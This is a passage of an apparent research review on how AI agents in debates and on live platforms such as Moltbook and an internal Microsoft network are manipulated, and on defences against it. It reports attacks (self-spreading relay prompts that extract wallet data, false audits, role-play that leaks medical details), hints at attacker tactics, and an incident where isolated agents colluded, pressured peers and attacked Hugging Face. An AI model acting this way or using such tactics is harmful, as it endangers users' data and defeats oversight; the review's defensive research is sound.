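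Of these 960 adopted answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After the agents had also read one another's reasoning, the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions. This was the same accuracy as when each agent reconsidered alone, but the debate used 57% more tokens.

The share of answers that change without peers varies widely between models. It was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Without measuring this share, researchers can easily credit peers with changes that the peers did not cause.

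Even when an agent switches to its peers' answer, the switch may not depend on the peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models each question twice, inserting six lines that asserted the same wrong answer before the second attempt. When the lines named no source, 66.5% of the right answers became wrong, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked the model to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

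One hostile agent that repeats itself might therefore do nearly as much damage as several that agree, and the invented peers in *MAD-Spear* may have added little to that attack. However, the models in this test had at most 9 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to persuade.

### When an agent settles on its new answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues studied debates among three copies of the same model. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. This question set, MAD Bench, is different from MADBench, the benchmark of attacks discussed earlier. As a control, the same agents reconsidered the questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

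To find out when agents settled on a new answer, the researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written in that round, and made it choose an option immediately. The table shows how often this choice matched the new answer in the original response.

| Model | After reading peers | After reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
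| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, it already favoured the new answer before writing any reasoning. Its explanation may therefore be a justification for a choice it had already made. A person or model monitoring the transcript could read a sensible argument and wrongly conclude that it had changed the agent's mind.

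On Qwen, Batra and colleagues also inserted other text before forcing the choice. Neutral filler did not reduce the difference between debate and reflection, but reasoning that the model had written for another question cut it from 43 points to 5. They conclude that some text that looks like reasoning can disrupt the early choice. But most of the reduction came from the reflection runs, where the match rate rose to 48%. It is unclear why irrelevant reasoning would make a solitary agent's next answer so much easier to predict.

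### Reasons, labels and reputations

The researchers measured a message's influence by comparing the probabilities an agent gave to two answers:

m = log p(peer's answer) − log p(agent's earlier answer)

When Qwen agents saw only their peers' final answers, m rose by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's earlier one by e^0.59, or about 1.8. When they saw the reasoning without the line stating the final answer, m rose by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. For Qwen, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined, and for Gemma 60%. On moral questions, its share was between 66% and 70% for all three models.

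Reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, so these shares probably include some influence from the answer itself. Short reasons seem to add much less influence than full arguments. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with scripted peers. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer on MMLU, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly. Adding a one-line reason raised this to 24.9%, while adding expressions of great certainty lowered it to 18.6%.

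An agent also gives more weight to text that appears to be its own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's previous opinion. The swap multiplied the odds in favour of that text by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They showed it four peer responses, three supporting the same wrong answer and one the right answer. The model moved to the wrong answer on 13% of questions when the responses were in a user's message, but on 60% when they were in the model's own earlier turns. These figures come from the model's internal activity just before it answered, rather than from answers it wrote freely.

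A debater that can only send messages normally cannot control these labels. An attacker who can edit an agent's memory can change them, and an attacker might also be able to influence them in a system that stores peers' messages as the agent's own turns.

A peer's reputation also affects whether agents adopt its answer. In another test, Batra and colleagues described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds that an agent gave the peer's answer.

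| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Track record had a greater effect than credentials on every model, and a professorship did not make up for a poor record. Part of this difference could be because "strong" and "poor" are further apart than "professor" and "member of the public". The researchers tried to correct for this by scaling the two changes inside the model to the same size. Track record still had 3.7 times the effect of credentials on Qwen, 14.3 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma.

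An attacker who can edit an agent's description would therefore do better to invent a good track record than a title. If a system keeps real records, an attacker might earn a good one by answering honestly for a while and lying only when it matters. The researchers did not test either approach directly, because the descriptions came from their prompt and not from the peer.

### Blocking a model's view of its peers

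Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier text as it processes each new token. Batra and colleagues left the peers' messages in the prompt but blocked attention to them from every later position. They compared this with replacing the messages with neutral filler. If both changes reduce the peers' influence equally, attention must have carried all of that influence.

Blocking attention removed all of the peer's influence on Llama and Gemma. The reductions were 132% and 117%, which means the block moved agents further from the peer's answer than the filler did. On Qwen, the reduction was 80%. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use the kind of attention that the researchers could block. The other 24 carry a running summary of the text, and the remaining influence probably passed through them. A security tool that examines only attention could therefore miss part of a hostile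 message's effect on such a model.

When the researchers blocked attention only from the final position, where the model begins its answer, they removed no more than about 30% of the peers' influence. Most of it had already entered the model's processing of the text between the peers' answers and that position.

Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for the layers of Llama where peers influence its answer. They recorded the model's internal state as it answered a question without peers, then copied that state into a run in which three peers defended a wrong answer. Copying it at layer 12 or earlier did not help, because later layers could still take in the peers' messages. Copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The peers therefore influence the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18.

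They also tested whether models yield to peers because developers train them to please users. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the original model, trained only to predict text, yielded at least as much as the version trained as an assistant. So the tendency exists before assistant training, which sometimes reduces it.

### From three opinions to one

For group decisions, Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with a vote on the opening answers. Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma. The gain of 0.5 points on Llama could be due to chance.

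Unanimous mistakes increased much more clearly. On Qwen, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer in 9.8% of cases after debate and 6.6% after reflection. On Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. Across the three models, the rate was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after reflection.

To describe how much independent evidence a group provides, the researchers calculate its number of effective independent voters:

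effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one agent's successes and failures and another's. Suppose each of three agents is wrong on 20% of the questions. If their errors are independent, any two of them are both wrong on 4% of the questions, ρ is 0, and the group has three effective voters. If they always fail together, any two are both wrong on 20%, ρ is 1, and the group has one effective voter. At 12%, halfway between, ρ is 0.5 and the group has 1.5 effective voters.

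The researchers followed some groups for twelve rounds and examined only the questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. Debating groups ended with 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, while groups whose agents reflected separately had 1.70 to 2.10. This restriction matters because agents also succeed or fail together on very easy or very hard questions.

A debate can go well and still have a low number of effective voters. If one agent finds the right answer and convincingly explains it to the other two, their agreement is useful, but it is not three separate confirmations. The danger comes when a user or a program treats it as three. For example, if a payment system requires three agents to approve a transfer but lets them discuss it first, the three may provide little more protection than one.

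When two of the three agents also agreed at the start and all three agreed at the end, the final answer was the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases. An attacker who can influence two of the opening answers may need to do little more to persuade the third agent. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimously supporting its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when the agents reflected alone.

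### Debates that go wrong without an attacker

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents with no assigned roles and no attacker. In one condition, the agents debated for three rounds, including the opening answers. In another, each agent revised its own answer alone. The agents then voted in both conditions. The questions were either mathematics problems with unusually large numbers or difficult problems in subjects such as physics and logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

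| Problems and model | One agent, one attempt | Group after debate | Group after separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Other subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

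Debate usually beat a single attempt, but it never beat separate revision, and it used more than twice as many tokens. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance.

Much of Ministral's collapse in mathematics may have come from the extra text its agents read rather than from persuasion. The agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses, but they agreed with one another less than agents that worked alone, which does not look like simple conformity. Accuracy was also low, at 31%, when the researchers gave them reasoning about unrelated problems instead. By the end of the debate, agents had found the right answer to 53% of the mathematics problems, but the vote chose it only 20.7% of the time.

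Conformity is a better explanation for the other groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the previous round's most common answer. Their definition of adoption does not clearly exclude agents that already held that answer, so the figure may overstate how many switched to it.

Mixing models does not reliably prevent such failures, despite the gains that Nilayam and colleagues saw with an honest outsider. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, two Llama agents and a weaker Mistral agent were less accurate after debate than a vote on their opening answers on all three question sets, by 8.0 points on common-sense questions, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on school mathematics. When one Llama agent and one Mistral agent debated with GPT-4o-mini, the group gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 in mathematics.

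Across these experiments, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Social pressure could explain this, but an agent may also be the only one with the right answer more often when that answer was a lucky guess. Telling agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reliably help, and often increased the number of right answers they abandoned.

An agent's ability to check an answer seems to matter more than its size. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, agents facing four peers who agreed on a wrong answer gave up 23% of their right answers on MMLU, 55% on graduate-level science questions and 71% on questions that required recalling an isolated fact. Resistance therefore varies with the question, whereas the Friedkin-Johnsen model treats stubbornness as a fixed trait. Even the model that resisted best on both sets of multiple-choice questions gave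 up 63% of its right answers on isolated facts.

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which agents give up easily. When the researchers counted only answers that agents had already kept after seeing one wrong answer from a peer, the rates were still 15% on MMLU and 34% in science. An attacker who can choose the question would do best to ask about a fact that the agents cannot check.

### Telling correction from manipulation

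Resisting pressure is useful only if an agent can still accept a valid correction. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi et al., 2026) measured both abilities in seven models. Simulated users, not peers in a debate, applied the pressure, so the results are only indirect evidence about multi-agent systems.

The users challenged some answers that were right and others that were wrong. For each kind of pressure, the researchers calculated a sensitivity score:

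d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the user's valid corrections that the model accepts, F is the share of false ones it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A model that accepts valid and false corrections equally often scores 0. One that accepts 84% of valid corrections and 16% of false ones scores about 2.

Only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong, scoring between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its score means little.

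Users could often change a model's answer just by naming a textbook, without saying what it contained. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, naming a book made five of the seven models more likely to yield and made four worse at telling whether the user was right. More forceful wording usually added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to yield. An attacker in a debate might also gain more from inventing a source than from insisting, which fits the earlier finding that even poor retrieved material made false arguments more persuasive.

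The researchers also tried an instruction to change an answer only if a fresh check or evidence supported the change. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna less willing to accept valid corrections as well as false claims, so its sensitivity did not improve.

A model that gives up correct answers under pressure may still refuse to take an unauthorised action. In a second test, users pressed customer-support agents to change an account's email address without valid verification. Five models never made the change, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B made it in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed to have authority.

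The good results for GPT-6 do not show how frontier models respond to peers. Repetition without a source, false authorship labels and invented track records all worked on models with no more than 10 billion parameters, but nobody has yet reported testing these, or the loss of independent opinions, on the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers cannot study the internal activity of closed models, but they could vary the peers' messages and descriptions and count changed answers. The nearest evidence is the MADBench test, in which colluding debaters rarely misled a group running on GPT-6 Astra.

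## Observations of agents on live platforms

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers set up a group of agents, gave it a task and discarded it afterwards. On a live platform, agents may run for weeks. They remember earlier conversations, build up reputations and act for different people, so a manipulated agent can keep affecting others long after an attack. Researchers also control much less on a live platform, so it is harder to tell why an agent did something.

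### Microsoft's test on an internal platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives the most detailed account. More than 100 agents ran on an internal platform, each on behalf of a person. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, with different instructions and memories. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, pay one another and trade goods. They also voted on one another's contributions, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts.

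After the agents had built up weeks of history, the researchers attacked the running system themselves. The results therefore describe deliberate attacks, not spontaneous incidents.

The first attack began with a private message to one agent. The message described a relay game in which each agent had to send back its owner's wallet data and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating until the agents reached their action limits. It circulated for more than twelve minutes in total and used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

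Laboratory tests had already shown that instructions can copy themselves, but here each agent also chose which agent to infect next. Each agent passed the message to only one other, so the reproduction number was 1 and the infection circulated without growing. Because the test group had only six agents, it is hard to estimate how far the message would have travelled among all 100.

### A false accusation, a false audit and a false role

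In the second attack, the researchers got one agent to post an invented warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then prompted a few others to vote for the post and add comments. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and more than a third of the comments came from the agent that posted it. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted in public, and the posting agent's owner had not approved the warning.

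The number of comments measures how much attention the accusation got, but not how many agents believed it. The 42 agents probably include those the researchers prompted and at least one critic. Microsoft Research does not report whether the accused agent lost access to any tools.

The third attack resembled *MAD-Spear*, in which one debater posed as several, but this attacker registered three real accounts. Each account contacted the victim about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story was asking the attacker again. After three messages in eight seconds, one victim named five agents it had private conversations with, summarised each conversation and listed the times and numbers of messages.

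Another victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt. A hostile debater usually cannot rewrite other agents' instructions, but that protection is lost if agents can edit their own prompts, and the change may outlast the conversation. Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents complied with the false audit but gives no number.

The fourth attack used role-play. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and asked it to report on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, all of which the first agent passed on to the attacker.

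Tian and colleagues had to edit system prompts to give agents harmful roles, whereas here an ordinary message was enough. A filter for copied text would also miss the attack, because the questionnaire was new. Microsoft Research does not report whether the target would have told the attacker the same things if asked directly, so it is unclear how much the intermediary helped, apart from hiding the attacker.

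### Resistance among the agents

A few agents became more cautious without specific instructions. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. During the false audit, some agents refused to accept other agents' agreement as proof.

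These warnings spread through the same forum as the false accusation, so the forum could help defenders as well as attackers. We can't tell how much the manifesto helped without attack success rates from before and after it. The agents might also have become harder to fool because they had already seen similar attacks.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another live test, with a more reassuring result. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. A tester used disguised text, an image and false claims of authority to try to make one agent broadcast a hostile instruction to others, but it refused every time. The results of the two tests may differ because of the model, the agent's instructions or the wording of the attack.

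### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like public forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a framework that can give them access to their owners' files and let them run commands. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

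In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the forum's first 17 days and labelled 18.3% of them harmful. Most of these fell into a "manipulative" class that includes fear appeals and demands for obedience, and human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this class. Of all posts, 1.5% were openly malicious. Some of these were attempts to get agents to reveal access keys, run unknown commands on their owners' computers or send their traffic through a stranger's server.

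These figures measure how much hostile material agents could encounter. As 10a Labs points out, they do not show whether any agent obeyed it.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that 4.9% of agents' replies to attacks during the first nine days were compliant, 7.5% warned about the attack or reported it, and 17.0% discussed it as a philosophical question. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) likewise found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms. Replies are an imperfect measure of obedience, however, because an agent can promise to comply and do nothing, or obey without replying.

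Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts, averaging 309 points compared with 51. Four posts with about 2.8 million points in total distort the attack average. Even if all 15,915 detected attacks were posts, those four received more than half of all attack-post points, and the rest averaged at most 136.

High vote scores are weak evidence that agents found the attacks persuasive. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset, and another post included working code to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

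### Leaks and posts by people

Some of Moltbook's best-known problems were ordinary security faults. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how the security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone, so an outsider could post as any agent without persuading it of anything. Microsoft (2026) reports similar problems with OpenClaw, where more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked access keys and other credentials within a week, and the plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

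Closing a database to outsiders stops them from stealing keys, but it does not stop an agent from revealing a key because another agent asks for it. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text on Moltbook that looked like access keys, but the count does not show whether agents posted them because other agents talked them into it.

People also wrote or directed many of the posts. 10a Labs traced 7,179 posts to two accounts that a single person probably controlled. That number is equal to about a sixth of the posts 10a Labs classed as harmful. One of the accounts posted 4,999 times in a minute.

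To separate such activity from that of autonomous agents, Li used the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake at regular intervals, whereas people intervene whenever they like. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a CoV of 1.3. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1). The rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena, including the agents' religion and their manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

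Irregular timing is not proof that a person wrote a post. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study, which alone could make an agent look irregular. If an agent posted every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, its 20 gaps would have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.45 unless the calculation left out the long one. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone are not enough to determine how much people directed the agents.

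Moltbook offers little firm evidence that agents manipulate one another on their own initiative. Assessing that claim requires knowing whether a person or an agent wrote a hostile post, even though the post may have the same effect on an agent that reads it in either case.

### Incidents between deployed agents

Searches of the news, the web and online research papers found no case of one deployed agent manipulating another in a structured debate. The searches did not include AI incident databases, and companies may not publish such cases.

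The closest case happened during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages while taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A coordinator agent assigned work and made some long-running agents "recruiters", which persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. Recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. One argued that another agent had nothing to lose because it had already seen an answer that would disqualify it. This was apparently wrong, since METR understands that OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared.

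This is good evidence that agents can press other agents to act against their own assigned goals. It is weaker evidence of deception, because the recruiters seem to have shared the mistaken belief. The agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, and most ran on an unreleased research model. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that these agents made mistakes.

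Two other cases from 2026 fit the description less well. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts in which agents used a public wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents were mostly cooperating, and the investigators could not see their private reasoning. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* covers an experiment in which agents with incompatible tasks on one computer killed one another's processes, a form of sabotage that required no persuasion.

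### Separating peer influence from other causes

Of the agents that had used OpenAI's unsanctioned message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined the attack. METR found that they did so both to help their peers and because they expected to learn how to cheat on the test. There was no comparable group of agents that could not see their peers, so it is unknown how many would have joined anyway.

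*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a controlled test of this question by the security company Check Point. An agent had to write a financial report but was forbidden to open the folder containing a file it needed. Before each step, it read messages from ten teammates, all of which the researchers had written in advance. The table shows how often the agent opened the folder.

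| Teammates' behaviour | Without this behaviour | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that obeying the rule cost more than breaking it | 33% | 9% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 33% | 17% |
| Eight teammates promised to obey, then broke the rule | 44% | 98% |

Arguments made the agent more careful, but its teammates' example led it to break the rule almost every time. It never mentioned a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations. An observer on a live platform who relied on agents' explanations could therefore miss this influence.

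The researchers had adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the 98% is not a typical rate. They also used a single model, which the article does not name. Still, the test could isolate a cause because only the teammates' messages changed. Agents on Microsoft's platform differed in model, instructions and history at once, and outsiders usually cannot see an agent's instructions on Moltbook.

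### How close these platforms come to a debate

Moltbook has little in common with a structured debate. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment, and that no thread went more than four replies deep. Only 4.1% of interacting pairs of agents replied to each other, whereas in a standard debate every agent responds to all the others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the forum only looks like social media and has no sustained exchange.

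Microsoft's platform comes closer to multi-agent debate. In the thread about the accused agent, dozens of agents discussed one claim, at least one disagreed, and all could vote. But the votes made posts more or less visible instead of choosing a final answer, and no rule required agents to reconsider their views.

The false audit is the attack most relevant to debate, because it exploited agents that looked to their peers for confirmation, as debaters do in every round. The relay game and the false role required agents that could choose whom to contact and held private information about different people. Agents in an ordinary debate about a factual question usually have neither that choice nor that information.

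## Tests of defences

Researchers need to measure how much a defence worsens a debate's results when nobody attacks, as well as how much it helps when somebody does. For example, if an agent ignores all its peers, a hostile one cannot mislead it, but it also learns nothing from the debate. Ideally, researchers also test each defence against an attacker who knows about it, but few have done this.

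### Warnings and false memories

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agents' system prompts. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* that such warnings can also make agents refuse harmless requests.

They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. Once the agents had started on a harmless research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Agents that accepted the instruction often passed it on in their own words. The researchers tried four defences, which they applied to every agent:

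- a passive warning to beware of suspicious messages;
- an active warning that also told agents to stop malicious instructions from spreading;
- a passive "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had refused a malicious message;
- an active vaccine, a false memory in which the agent had refused and then alerted its colleagues.

The warnings did not mention explosions, and the false memories were about other events, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address. The researchers measured cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and counting how many they carried out. The table gives averages over several OpenAI models from 2024.

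| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive warning | 87% | 52% |
| Active warning | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

All four defences prevented some explosions, but the differences between them are small. The active vaccine and the active warning differ by only four runs out of 180. The defences differ much more clearly in their effect on cooperation, which only the warnings reduced.

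The trade-off was most extreme for the newest version of GPT-4o tested. Each warning prevented every explosion, but agents accepted 26% of harmless requests with the passive warning and 17% with the active one, down from 92%. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion and left acceptance at 92%. Perhaps an example teaches agents what a malicious message looks like, while a general warning makes them more likely to reject anything unusual.

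The vaccines' effectiveness varied by model. With GPT-4o mini, half of the runs ended in an explosion with or without the passive vaccine, compared with 14% with the active vaccine. Warnings may have made GPT-3.5 less safe, but with 36 runs per condition, that result could be due to chance.

The cooperation test probably overstates how much warnings hinder ordinary work, because it used the kind of odd request most likely to arouse suspicion. Peigné and colleagues did not measure whether the laboratory's research suffered. The laboratory's agents also divided up their work instead of debating.

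Abedini and colleagues instructed the honest agents in debates to be more stubborn, more persuasive or both, and attacks generally succeeded less often. Making honest agents more persuasive helped most consistently, probably because their messages then competed better with the attacker's. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, benefited little, and the researchers suspect it had trouble keeping to its assigned traits.

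Stubborn agents cause problems here too, because they are less likely to agree, and one that is wrong pulls the group toward its mistake. Basta and colleagues saw a similar problem when an instruction to demand evidence made GPT-6 Luna less likely to accept valid corrections.

### Filtering what agents read

A filter removes suspicious answers before an honest agent reads them. Ju and colleagues adapted three filters from earlier work on groups with unreliable members and tested them against their trained insider.

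Under W-MSR, each honest agent ignores the dissenting peer whose answer has the least support among the replies it received. If an agent that favours A receives the answers A, A and D, the filter removes the argument for D. This protects the agent if D is the insider's answer, but hides a correction if D is right.

In CP-WBFT, each agent ignores every peer less confident than itself. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a faulty agent had defeated confidence filtering by always claiming full confidence. Ju and colleagues therefore measured confidence from the probability that an agent's model assigned to its stated answer. They expected the insider to score low because the software had fixed its answer in advance.

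Lee and colleagues proposed SAC as an alternative that filters replies by quality. A language model scores the replies, and each agent ignores the peer with the lowest score, but only if that score is below the agent's own.

The table shows how many of the honest agents' final answers were correct.

| Filter | Without an attack | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Support (W-MSR) | 68% | 46% |
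| Quality (SAC) | 68% | 37% |
| Confidence (CP-WBFT) | 68% | 32% |

The filters reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point when there was no attack, but the best one recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the insider.

The filters' rules suggest some reasons. The support filter hides at most one dissenter, and an insider that has persuaded another agent no longer has the least popular answer. The confidence filter protects hesitant agents least, because few peers are less confident than they are. The quality filter can fail if the insider's argument also persuades the model that scores it.

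The quality filter had larger drawbacks in the game in which three honest agents try to settle on the same number. Without an attack, it reduced the share of successful games from 46% to 25%. It also needed twelve model calls per round in addition to the three agents' own replies. The confidence filter increased the success rate to 72% without an attack, but the trained insider held the rate to 14% with or without the filter.

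The game also shows that a defence can look far more effective if it is tested only against a crude attacker. The support filter, which in this game removes the highest and lowest numbers, raised the success rate from 30% to 66% against an attacker that chose numbers at random, but only from 14% to 23% against the trained insider.

### Training agents on recorded attacks

Ju and colleagues had much better results when they trained the honest agents to resist. They recorded debates with an earlier version of the insider and collected everything an honest agent had read before each reply. The agent's model then wrote several new replies to the same material. The researchers labelled a reply "consistent" if it matched the agent's answer at that point in a debate without an attack, and "swayed" otherwise. They trained the model on 5,652 pairs of replies to prefer the consistent one in each pair.

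The trained agents got 71% of the answers right without an attack and 69% with the insider. They had not been trained on the attack from Bozdag and colleagues, but they still got 68% right under it, compared with 43% for untrained agents.

This training rewards an agent for keeping the answer it would have given without the insider, even if that answer is wrong, so it could also have made agents reject good corrections. Their accuracy in debates without an attack did not fall, which suggests that the training did little harm of this kind, at least on new questions from the collection it used.

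The more serious limitation is that both attackers used arguments that had worked on untrained agents, and neither trained against the improved ones. An attacker with access to the system could do that training, since the original attack needed only a few thousand debates. The defence also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

### Trust based on past answers

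In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an attacker has less influence if the honest agents give it less weight. Abedini and colleagues tried to reduce this weight with trust scores. A central operator asks the agents questions with known answers and scores each agent on how often it is right. The other agents see this score next to its messages and are instructed to follow the trusted agents rather than a simple majority.

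The researchers tested three ways of setting the scores:

- Warm-up scores come from ten questions asked before the debates. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64 and 50% gives 0.25. The scores then stay fixed.
- Updated scores start at 0.5 for everyone. The operator adjusts them after a random fifth of the questions in the actual debates.
- Combined scores start from the warm-up and also change during the debates.

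Against an attacker that always gave wrong answers, warm-up scores reduced the average attack success rate over five models from 22% to 7%. Updated scores reduced the average to 12%, although on MiniMax-M2.5 the rate rose from 10% to 16%.

The researchers then let the attacker adapt by answering the warm-up questions correctly and lying only afterwards. The table gives the attack success rates, with those for the attacker that did not adapt in the first two columns.

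| Model | No scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, adaptive attacker | Combined scores, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The adaptive attacker exploited the warm-up scores. Because of them, the honest agents had instructions to follow the attacker, which would otherwise have been just one agent among several. On GPT-OSS-120B, the attack succeeded about ten times as often as with no defence.

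Updating the scores during the debates undid much of this damage, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than without scores. The attack's average success rate was 22%, the same as with no defence. The abstract's statement that the defence "effectively defends against manipulation" therefore overstates how well it works against this attacker.

This was a worst case in one respect, because the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, but attackers could do more in other respects. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate only specific decisions that the test questions do not cover. The scores also depend only on the answer an agent gives before it reads its peers' messages, so an attacker could probably keep its good score by opening with the right answer and then pretending to change its mind. The researchers did not test this tactic.

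The defence also needs a steady supply of questions with known answers. These are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder for many of the tasks people would actually give a group of agents.

### Detecting hostile agents

An operator could instead look for the attacker in the messages. Ju and colleagues had a language model read each finished debate and name any dishonest agent. It identified the insider from Bozdag and colleagues in 59% of debates but the new insider in only 13%. In debates without an attack, it named an honest agent 20.5% of the time. Removing every named agent would therefore have removed an honest agent from a debate without an attack more often than it removed the new insider from a debate with one.

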